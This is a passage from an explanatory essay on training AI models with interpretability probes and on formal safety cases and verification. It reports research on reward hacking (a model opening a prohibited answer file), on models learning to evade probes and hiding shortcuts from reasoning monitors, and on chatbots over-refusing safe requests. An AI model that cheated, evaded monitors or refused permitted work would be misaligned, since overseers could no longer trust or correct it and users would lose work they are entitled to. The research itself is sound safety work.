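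Choosing actions by an internal score can also fail because the score is a poor guide to success. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes an experiment with Octo, a network that controls robots. Some of its SAE features tracked the stage of the task and were associated with success. The experimenters generated several candidate action sequences and picked those that scored highest on these features. The scores rose a lot, but the robot succeeded in only one of four simulated episodes, no better than when sequences were picked at random. Without intervention, Octo succeeded in all four. Four episodes are very few, and the experimenters did not retrain the network, but the result illustrates that a feature can accompany success without causing it.

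### A probe as the reward

Probes can also supply a reward for training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, published in February 2026, applies this to hallucinations, the false claims that language models make confidently. Checking each claim with a web search is too slow and expensive for training that needs huge numbers of rewards. Goodfire instead had Google's Gemini 2.5 check a set of claims from a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, and trained probes on the results.

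One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's text, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a correction or a retraction, and two further probes grade it to produce the reward. Training took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. With Gemini and web search as the judge, the same money would have paid for three to five steps.

On 999 new prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only about 10 percentage points of this came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it, which stopped it from building on earlier mistakes, and 12.5 came from the corrections themselves. Inserting corrections into the original model's text, without any retraining, gave an improvement of 24.9 points. Most of the full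 system's improvement therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model answers a question.

Goodfire ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text, so the new model could earn a higher reward by writing something different, but not by changing its own activations. The probes still worked on the new model's activations after training.

### "Do not express" and "do not rely"

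Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, also from Goodfire, turn this into a general method called *mechanistic shaping*. It narrows down an underspecified goal by adding a rule about concepts:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{R}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega(\theta) \leq \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss on the task, $\omega$ measures how much the model breaks the rule, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest violation the developer will tolerate. In practice, training minimises $\mathcal{R} + \lambda\omega$. A larger $\lambda$ enforces the rule more strongly, but no finite value guarantees that the model stays within the limit.

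An *expression* rule, "do not express this concept", limits how much the concept appears in the model's outputs or activations. A *reliance* rule, "do not rely on this concept", lets the model represent the concept but limits the concept's effect on its answers. For example, a system that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender but must not base its decision on it. Some tasks can require a model to follow one rule and break the other. To refuse a harmful request, a chatbot has to rely on the concept of harm without expressing it.

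For expression, $\omega$ adds up a probe's scores over the text that the model writes. For reliance, it is the average of $\nu^2$, where $\nu$ measures how the answer responds to the concept. If $z$ is the layer's activations, $v$ is the concept's direction and $s(z)$ is the score for an answer, the simplest choice is

$$\nu = \nabla s(z) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along $v$.

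In the earlier pedestrian detector example, every pedestrian in the training images is on a crossing. Let $p$ and $c$ be the strengths of the detector's "pedestrian" and "crossing" features, and let its score be $s = w_p\, p + w_c\, c$. Since $p = c$ in every training image, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. The reliance penalty for "crossing", $w_c^2$, is lowest at $w_c = 0$, which leaves $w_p = 1$, the detector the engineer wanted. But the engineer still has to notice that crossings are the problem and find the direction that represents them in the network.

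Rules can also include conditions. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue when it is visible and by the ears otherwise. They used SAE features to represent both the condition and the body parts. Maps of the image areas that influenced the classifier suggested that it followed the rule. Nobody had to mark tongues or ears in the training images, and the rule would have been hard to write in terms of pixels.

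### Removing a shortcut

Fel and colleagues tested reliance rules on their own version of Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds. In the 2,066 training pictures, every water bird appeared on a water background and every land bird on land, so a model could predict the labels from the background alone. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handled worst. DINOv2, an image network, reached 51.6% with ordinary training. With a penalty for relying on the background, it reached between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the penalty.

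They found the background's direction by placing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the differences in activations. This required knowing which shortcut to remove, but not the birds' species.

With the network's earlier layers fixed, penalising the average difference gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 80% for the direction of a probe trained on the same images, even though the probe's direction was better for detecting the concept. A probe can use anything that helps tell the backgrounds apart, whereas the average difference captures what changes when the background changes. Someone with an accurate probe for "crossing" might therefore still need a different direction for the rule.

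Developers may not know the shortcut in advance. In chest X-rays, a classifier for collapsed lungs can learn to detect the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Fel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect SAE features and pick out those that were not evidence of the disease. Ordinary training gave 33.3% worst-group accuracy, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Training with some of the penalties based on Claude's choices gave at least 56.0%. However, the researchers used drain labels to choose the settings, and each group in the test set had only 25 patients.

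### Sycophancy that nobody can find in the data

The sycophancy experiment is stronger evidence for using internal variables, because the researchers could not find the problem in the training examples. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to a factual question when the user objects. It becomes much more common in the language model OLMo 3 during a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A language model used to judge those answers classified fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected answers than preferred ones.

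The likely cause is that a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small one wrote the rejected ones. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and OLMo seems to learn the overall difference between the two. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs barely helped.

Fel and colleagues instead penalised the effect of a sycophancy direction on the model's preference for one answer over the other. Sycophancy stayed at about the same level as before this stage, and the model kept nearly all the improvement on standard benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 billion and 32 billion weights. Several other reliance penalties that had worked on the bird pictures did not work here, so developers may need to try more than one penalty.

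### Penalising signs of cheating

Fel and colleagues tested an expression rule using reward hacking. They gave the model Qwen3.5-9B a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A file contained the exact target, but the instructions prohibited opening it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of runs in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

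The shaped reward subtracts a probe score:

$$r' = r - \lambda s.$$

Here $s$ is the highest score in a run, measured in standard deviations above the average for a group of 32 runs, and $\lambda$ is at most 0.4. A run two standard deviations above average therefore loses up to 0.8 from a maximum reward of 1. In one version, the direction came from invented examples of honest and dishonest solutions to unrelated programming tasks. All the versions nearly eliminated cheating, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles without opening the file. The more obvious remedy of discarding the runs that cheated worked in only one of three attempts.

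Defining honesty as not opening the file is lenient, because the model could get full marks through another shortcut. The prompt gave a range for the target, and the target was always the lowest number in that range. The model may have learned to give that number instead of opening the file.

A test on chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on, is more convincing. A prohibited file again contained the answer. The original model opened it in 30% of runs, and the model given ordinary training on the number puzzle opened it in 99%. The shaped models opened it in at most 0.4% of runs and solved 48–71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26% for the original.

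### How a concept escapes its probe

A probe can stop detecting a concept that the model still uses. Fel and colleagues describe three ways detection can fail, and in one of them the layer no longer contains the concept.

**The concept moves.** If training penalises only one direction, the network can store the same information in another. In a simplified network, let $x$ be the concept's value and $W_x$ the weights that write it into a layer. Let $w$ be the direction that the next layer reads, and let $P$ delete the penalised direction. During training, $W_x$ changes at the rate

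$$\dot W_x = -(Pw)\, \mathbb{E}[\delta x],$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Once $P$ has deleted a useful concept, the network's errors are correlated with $x$, so the right-hand side is not zero. Training immediately starts to write the concept back, along a direction that the next layer already reads. With the bird pictures, Fel and colleagues therefore recalculated the background's direction regularly. Doing so every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

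**The concept disappears.** One common penalty multiplies the answer's sensitivity to the concept by the concept's strength:

$$\nu = (\nabla s(z) \cdot v)\,(z \cdot v).$$

This is zero if the answer ignores the concept, but also if the layer no longer represents it. In some of the bird experiments, the background disappeared, and even a new nonlinear probe could not detect it. That is harmless for a bird classifier, but it would be a problem if people wanted to monitor the concept.

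**The concept becomes nonlinear.** Suppose a layer stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$. When there is a crossing, they are equal, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When there is none, they are opposite, either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0) in both cases, and no linear probe can separate them. But the product $ab$ is 1 with a crossing and −1 without, and the next layer can calculate it with ReLUs, because for these values

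$$ab = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|a + b| - |a - b|\big).$$

Fel and colleagues found a code of this general kind when they applied LEACE, a method for erasing linear information, at the ninth layer of DINOv2. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random example with the concept a higher score than a random example without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the erasure, a new linear probe for the background scored 0.59, while a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later.

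Recalculating the direction often helps when a concept moves, but it can also encourage the network to encode the concept nonlinearly. In a small simulated network, recalculating it every 20 steps or more allowed the concept to return in a linear form. Recalculating it every ten steps or fewer kept linear probe scores near zero, but the network's accuracy after a fresh erasure was still 0.80. Accuracy could not have exceeded 0.652 without the concept, so the network was still using it in a form the linear probe could no longer find. This was a single run of a toy model, but it shows why a low probe score is not enough evidence that a rule has worked.

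### Five levels of monitoring

When someone reports that a concept is "still monitorable" after training, the claim depends on how much of the monitor they had to change. Fel and colleagues define five levels:

| Level | Monitor | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | The old probe still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still linearly readable there |
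| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer contains the concept in some form |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The concept is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the inputs or outputs | An outside reader can detect it, whether or not the trained model's activations reveal it |

If level 1 fails and level 2 succeeds, the concept has probably moved to a different direction. In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new linear probe still classified perfectly.

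Whether the original probe survives depends a lot on how its score enters training. Let $C(\tau)$ be the total probe score for a text $\tau$, and let $\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the model writes it. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla C(\tau)].$$

The first part makes high-scoring texts less likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score, which directly trains the model to evade the probe. Developers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number, or by calculating it on a frozen copy of the model.

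Fel and colleagues compared these choices on the number puzzle and in an experiment on harmful answers:

| Measurement | Before training | Original probe, second part removed | Original probe, second part kept | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the prohibited file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

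For harmful answers, the whole reward came from a probe that measured a harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of the model. This training reduced the harmfulness score of two small chatbots from about 0.7 to 0.01, while training directly through a probe reduced it to 0.16 and 0.19. However, the chatbots trained with a frozen copy refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for those trained directly through a probe. With much longer training, the frozen-copy versions also began to produce long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Freezing the copy protected the probe, but the model could still exploit the probe's mistakes through the text it produced.

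After one chatbot was trained through a probe for 400 updates, that probe's AUROC was 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87, but training them requires labelled examples. These are easy to get for the number puzzle, because a log records whether the model opened the file, but nobody has a comparable log for deception.

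Fel and colleagues also cite studies by Gupta and Jenner, by Cundy and Gleave, and by Bailey and colleagues as evidence that training can teach a model to evade a detector. They warn that this can happen even when the score is used only as a reward, so removing the second part of the gradient reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning as well, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

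Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

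This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The result does not carry over directly to probes, because written reasoning is text rather than activations, but it shows a model becoming harder to monitor without cheating any less.

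### Should developers train on interpretability?

Critics think developers should keep interpretability tools out of training. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes a 2022 warning by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argues that developers should train only on a model's final outputs. If they also train on the tool that reveals misbehaviour, they reward the model for hiding the misbehaviour, and the tool stops detecting it.

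Goodfire replies that training usually changes a model's behaviour much more easily than its representations, provided that it cannot act directly on the activations the probe reads. Fel and colleagues add that avoiding interpretability does not avoid the problem, because developers who adjust the reward until the cheating they notice disappears may also be selecting for cheating they cannot detect. For sycophancy, the alternatives of filtering data or adjusting rewards did not work. Fel and colleagues also argue that the ways concepts escape follow patterns, so developers can choose monitors to match, though they accept that concepts may also escape in other ways.

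Byrnes agrees with the critics about straightforward training of language models, but thinks a different design might be safer. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain seems to base some rewards on its own internal beliefs. Byrnes suggests that this works because the brain updates beliefs according to how well they predict events, and desires according to reward, so the reward doesn't directly push the belief to become unreadable. Language models don't separate these two kinds of update.

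Even this design could fail. If a plan to deceive people without triggering the alarm occurred by chance, the reward would make it more likely to recur. A probe on a frozen copy has the same problem, because it can't penalise deception it doesn't detect.

The favourable experiments come mostly from one company that promotes this kind of training, and used models with at most 32 billion weights. Fel and colleagues consider it an open question whether the results will hold for the largest models. The case for training on a probe is strongest when developers can check the behaviour another way, as with the prohibited file. It is much weaker for deception, where a probe may be one of the few sources of evidence and developers may have no labelled examples for building a replacement.

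## How much formalisation work a readable model would save

If interpretability research succeeded completely, every feature in a car's braking network would have an accurate name, and an engineer could follow how each one leads to the decision to brake. The engineer would still be far from having a formal *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Making that argument requires stating what the car must do, modelling the world it drives in, describing what the network computes, and proving that the car meets the requirement in that world.

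| Job | Saving | What readable internals would remove | What they would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the requirement | Some | Much of the need to define "pedestrian" in pixels, because a rule could mention the network's own variable | Deciding what the car should do, checking that the variable matches what people mean, and covering pedestrians the network misses |
| Modelling the world | Little | Some guesswork, if the network has learned facts about traffic that engineers can extract | Brakes, sensors, weather and other people, which engineers have to measure |
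| Describing the network | Nearly all | The search for features and circuits, and most of the testing | Small effects that no named feature explains |
| Producing the proof | Depends on the network | The search for a strategy, if the network follows a tidy algorithm | Limiting the small effects and the rounding errors |

These are rough judgements. The savings are uneven because interpretability yields facts about the network, while the requirement and the world model mostly concern things outside it. For example, an engineer who could read a network perfectly might find that it encodes the assumption that wet roads grip as well as dry ones, but only a test on a wet road would show that the assumption is wrong.

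### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known plan for formal safety cases leaves out the job of describing the network. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group several research programmes under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. All of them rely on three components, which come in weaker and stronger versions:

| Component | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
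|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can read | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | English that an opaque AI interprets | Formal rules that AI writes and people audit part by part |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | A standard set of tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

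On this scale, a written constitution for a chatbot is a weak specification, and a rule that uses a trained recogniser to define "stop sign" is somewhere in the middle.

The world model is there because harm happens in the world. Without one, a verifier can only relate a network's outputs to its inputs. But the guarantee is then only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case, in which the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. If a proof shows that the system is safe in the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least

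$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the guarantee for a full hour is about 96.5%, which allows a failure in one hour out of 28. Reading the network better would not improve this figure, because $\varepsilon$ measures errors about the world.

Interpretability still helps with the world model, the specification and the verifier. People have to trust the world model, so ideally they should be able to understand it, even if AI has to learn much of it from data. Some specifications refer to the AI's internals. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs. Verifiers work better on components that are modular and easier to interpret.

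Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model should instead allow a set of possible behaviours, and that the proof should cover every one. For example, a car's world model might let a pedestrian on the pavement move in any direction at up to three metres per second. Nobody then has to predict what the pedestrian will do, but the car may have to drive very slowly past every bus stop.

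Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an alternative that depends entirely on interpretability: extracting a readable policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the trained network and proving its safety directly, much as compact proofs do for tiny networks. They expect this to be harder in many cases, because a good policy can be far more complicated than the world it acts in. For example, a program that plays chess well is longer than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. Driving is less clear, because its "rules" include what other drivers do. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the harder approach may differ from one field to another.

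### Checking outputs instead of weights

If every output has to pass a check before it takes effect, it matters much less how the AI produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues give as one example a language model that translates programs from C into Rust. Without using the model's weights, a verifier proves that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws.

A similar design works for machines that act continuously. An opaque controller drives, a simple backup controller can bring the car to a stop, and a monitor switches to the backup before it is too late for the backup to work. Suppose a stationary obstacle is $d$ metres ahead, the car is travelling at $v$ metres per second, and the backup can slow it by $b$ metres per second every second. If the opaque controller wants to hold its speed for another $\Delta t$ seconds, the monitor allows this only if

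$$d - v\,\Delta t \ \geq\ \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The right-hand side is the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with $b = 8$ and steps of a tenth of a second, the obstacle must be at least 27 metres away. This check doesn't require knowing why the opaque controller would keep going. However, if rain reduces $b$ to 4, the safe distance is 52 metres, and a monitor that still uses 8 will switch too late.

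The monitor also needs a value for $d$. Radar can supply it without a definition of "pedestrian", but then the car may also brake for a steel plate lying on the road, a fault that the US braking standard tests for. To stop for the person but not the plate, the car needs a network that distinguishes them, and the monitor has no independent way to check whether that network is right. Output checks therefore work well for programs and plans, whose consequences a verifier can calculate, but they do not remove the need to understand perception networks.

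### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the situations that matter most. Supporters reply that the model has to be right but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the temperature itself. For a machine that makes DNA, they argue, one can guarantee that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies. That may be acceptable for a DNA machine, but a car that treats every uncertain shape as a person would be hard to sell.

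Another complaint is that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to show that the approach is feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI to show why it matters. The published reply concedes much of this. It does not recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do, and it does not promise to give an AI good goals. It argues that power grids, supply chains and secure software are valuable enough to justify the approach, and that protecting them would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do.

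Critics also ask how anyone could specify that an AI must not manipulate people. Supporters suggest accepting an answer only if there is a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves no room for a hidden message. This is a clever solution for tasks with a single right answer, but most useful work, including most programming, doesn't have one.

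A guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model assumes, so operators would still need to monitor the system after deployment to find out when an assumption fails, for example when a road assumed to be dry is wet. Critics' objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring unnecessary therefore seems weaker.

### ARIA's change of plan

Critics also wanted to see working demonstrations, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to fund some. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a programme of the same name with a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple led it at first, and Nora Ammann has since taken over. The programme originally aimed to show advanced AI doing valuable work in safety-critical industries, with a verifier as gatekeeper.

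In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for this workflow. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for this went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that early international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

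ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. In a funding call that closed in July 2026, it sought teams to build and verify security-critical software, and other teams to attack it. Existing projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end, and the whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

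ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the approach, and secure software is urgently needed. But the programme has moved towards the systems that are easiest to formalise, so it is now less likely to answer critics who doubt that these guarantees can extend to the physical world.

### When proofs become cheap

Software verification used to take a great deal of expert labour. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). According to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025), seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and its original proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a day of work per line of code.

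AI has changed this within about a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts it at a billion lines. No person will read proofs of either length, and nobody has to, because, as Kleppmann points out, a proof checker rejects any nonsense that a language model writes.

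The seL4 proofs establish much more than Claude's theorems do, which makes the comparison uneven. They show that the kernel does what its specification requires, and the developers have kept extending them. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that, on 64-bit Arm chips, the kernel stops one application from learning another's information without permission. Claude's theorems show that 239 test programs exit normally and never crash or misuse memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover only inputs under 64 MB and a model of one type of processor running Linux.

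The requirement "it does not crash" also fits almost any program, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. This requirement has no useful counterpart for a trained network, which only multiplies, adds and compares numbers and so hardly ever crashes. A proof that the braking network always returns some answer would be nearly worthless.

### Why code is easier than weights

The other three jobs are easier for ordinary software too. A program's "world" is mostly a processor and an operating system, which engineers designed and documented, while no comparable documentation exists for rush-hour traffic. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what may be the first published proof to cover everything a Linux process does while running a program compiled for x86, the type of processor in most PCs. The proof is about the machine code,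 so it doesn't require trusting the compiler.

Source code also comes in named pieces. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy the main implementation of Python, one function at a time, into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A typical function, `get_len_of_range`, begins by requiring that the step is not zero, which gives the proof an assumption to use. Agents tested each copy against real Python before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the result. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of the total, and the work had produced 418 bug reports.

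Copying a neural network into Lean would be far easier, because everything except the list of weights fits in a few lines. But the copy would lack intermediate facts to prove. Code usually avoids crashing for a reason its programmer had in mind, such as checking the length of a list before reading from it, and a proof can follow that reason. A network may do the right thing only because thousands of small effects happen to cancel, a problem researchers have already met in the networks that find the largest number.

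If a bug in a program blocks a proof, an agent can change a line and leave the rest of the code alone, whereas retraining a network to fix a fault can invalidate the whole proof.

A readable network could narrow this gap. If its algorithm turned out to be tidy, agents could rewrite it as ordinary code and prove things about that code. Dalrymple and colleagues list this as one way to avoid verifying networks. Interpretability would then become more valuable as proofs became easier to produce. For ordinary software, though, easier proof mainly shifts the work to other tasks. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, find in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. A readable network helps less with those choices.

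### Can people read the specification?

A proof checker can reject a bad proof but not a bad specification. Ammann accepts that as proofs multiply, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit these carefully. This raises the question of how well people can do so.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tested this in *STL* using *signal temporal logic*, a notation for rules about time. $F_{[0,20]}$ means "at some moment in the first 20 steps", and $G_{[0,20]}$ means "at every moment" in those steps. Participants considered a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue robot has to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into a red robot. They saw a starting position and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win.

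It is easy to get this wrong. Take the specification

$$F_{[0,20]}(\text{at flag}) \ \wedge\ F_{[0,20]}(\text{at home}).$$

A rule for "fetch the flag and come home" should put the return after the visit, as in $F_{[0,20]}(\text{at flag} \wedge F_{[0,20]}(\text{at home}))$. If the rule instead requires being at the flag and being at home separately, a robot that starts at home satisfies the second part immediately, so it can walk to the flag and stay there.

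Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases by choosing one of three answers: the specification is valid, no plan can meet it, or some plans meet it but still lose. They averaged 13.6 correct answers, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the study were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants also tended to make the dangerous mistake, usually accepting specifications that allowed the robot to lose, although they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Translating the symbols into English or drawing a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. The 13 people familiar with formal methods tended to do somewhat better, but they were just as confident when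 wrong as when right.

The study has clear limits. The game was new to everyone, the training was short, and a correct answer earned only 67 cents. Experts usually write specifications and have less practice at finding holes in them. But the formulas were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and a real car would need far more. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but their authors. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues later tried active learning, a standard teaching method, and reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (2024) that using the formulas to validate systems was still difficult.

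People seem to do better with concrete cases. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) studied how researchers and students misunderstand a related logic. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of that study in which people judged whether a particular run obeyed a formula, and found higher scores than in their own experiment. The tasks and participants differed, so this is only weak evidence, but it supports their advice to show people example runs alongside the formula. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI to look for cases where two candidate specifications give different results. For the flag rule, the AI might show the robot standing at the flag until time runs out, and almost anyone would spot the problem.

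A formal statement that people cannot read replaces the original problem with a smaller one. A page of rules is much easier to examine than millions of lines of proof or billions of weights, and anyone who finds a bad case can show it to everyone else. How much this helps depends on what the rules are about. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days, working largely on its own. The theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can confirm that Claude proved the right thing.

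The braking rule $w \cdot a(x) > c \Rightarrow f(x) = \text{brake}$ also fits on one line, but $w$ is a list of perhaps thousands of numbers, and studying the formula will not reveal whether $w$ stands for pedestrians. Even if proofs took little effort, people would still need to understand the network to know what a rule like this requires, and a readable network would help them do that.
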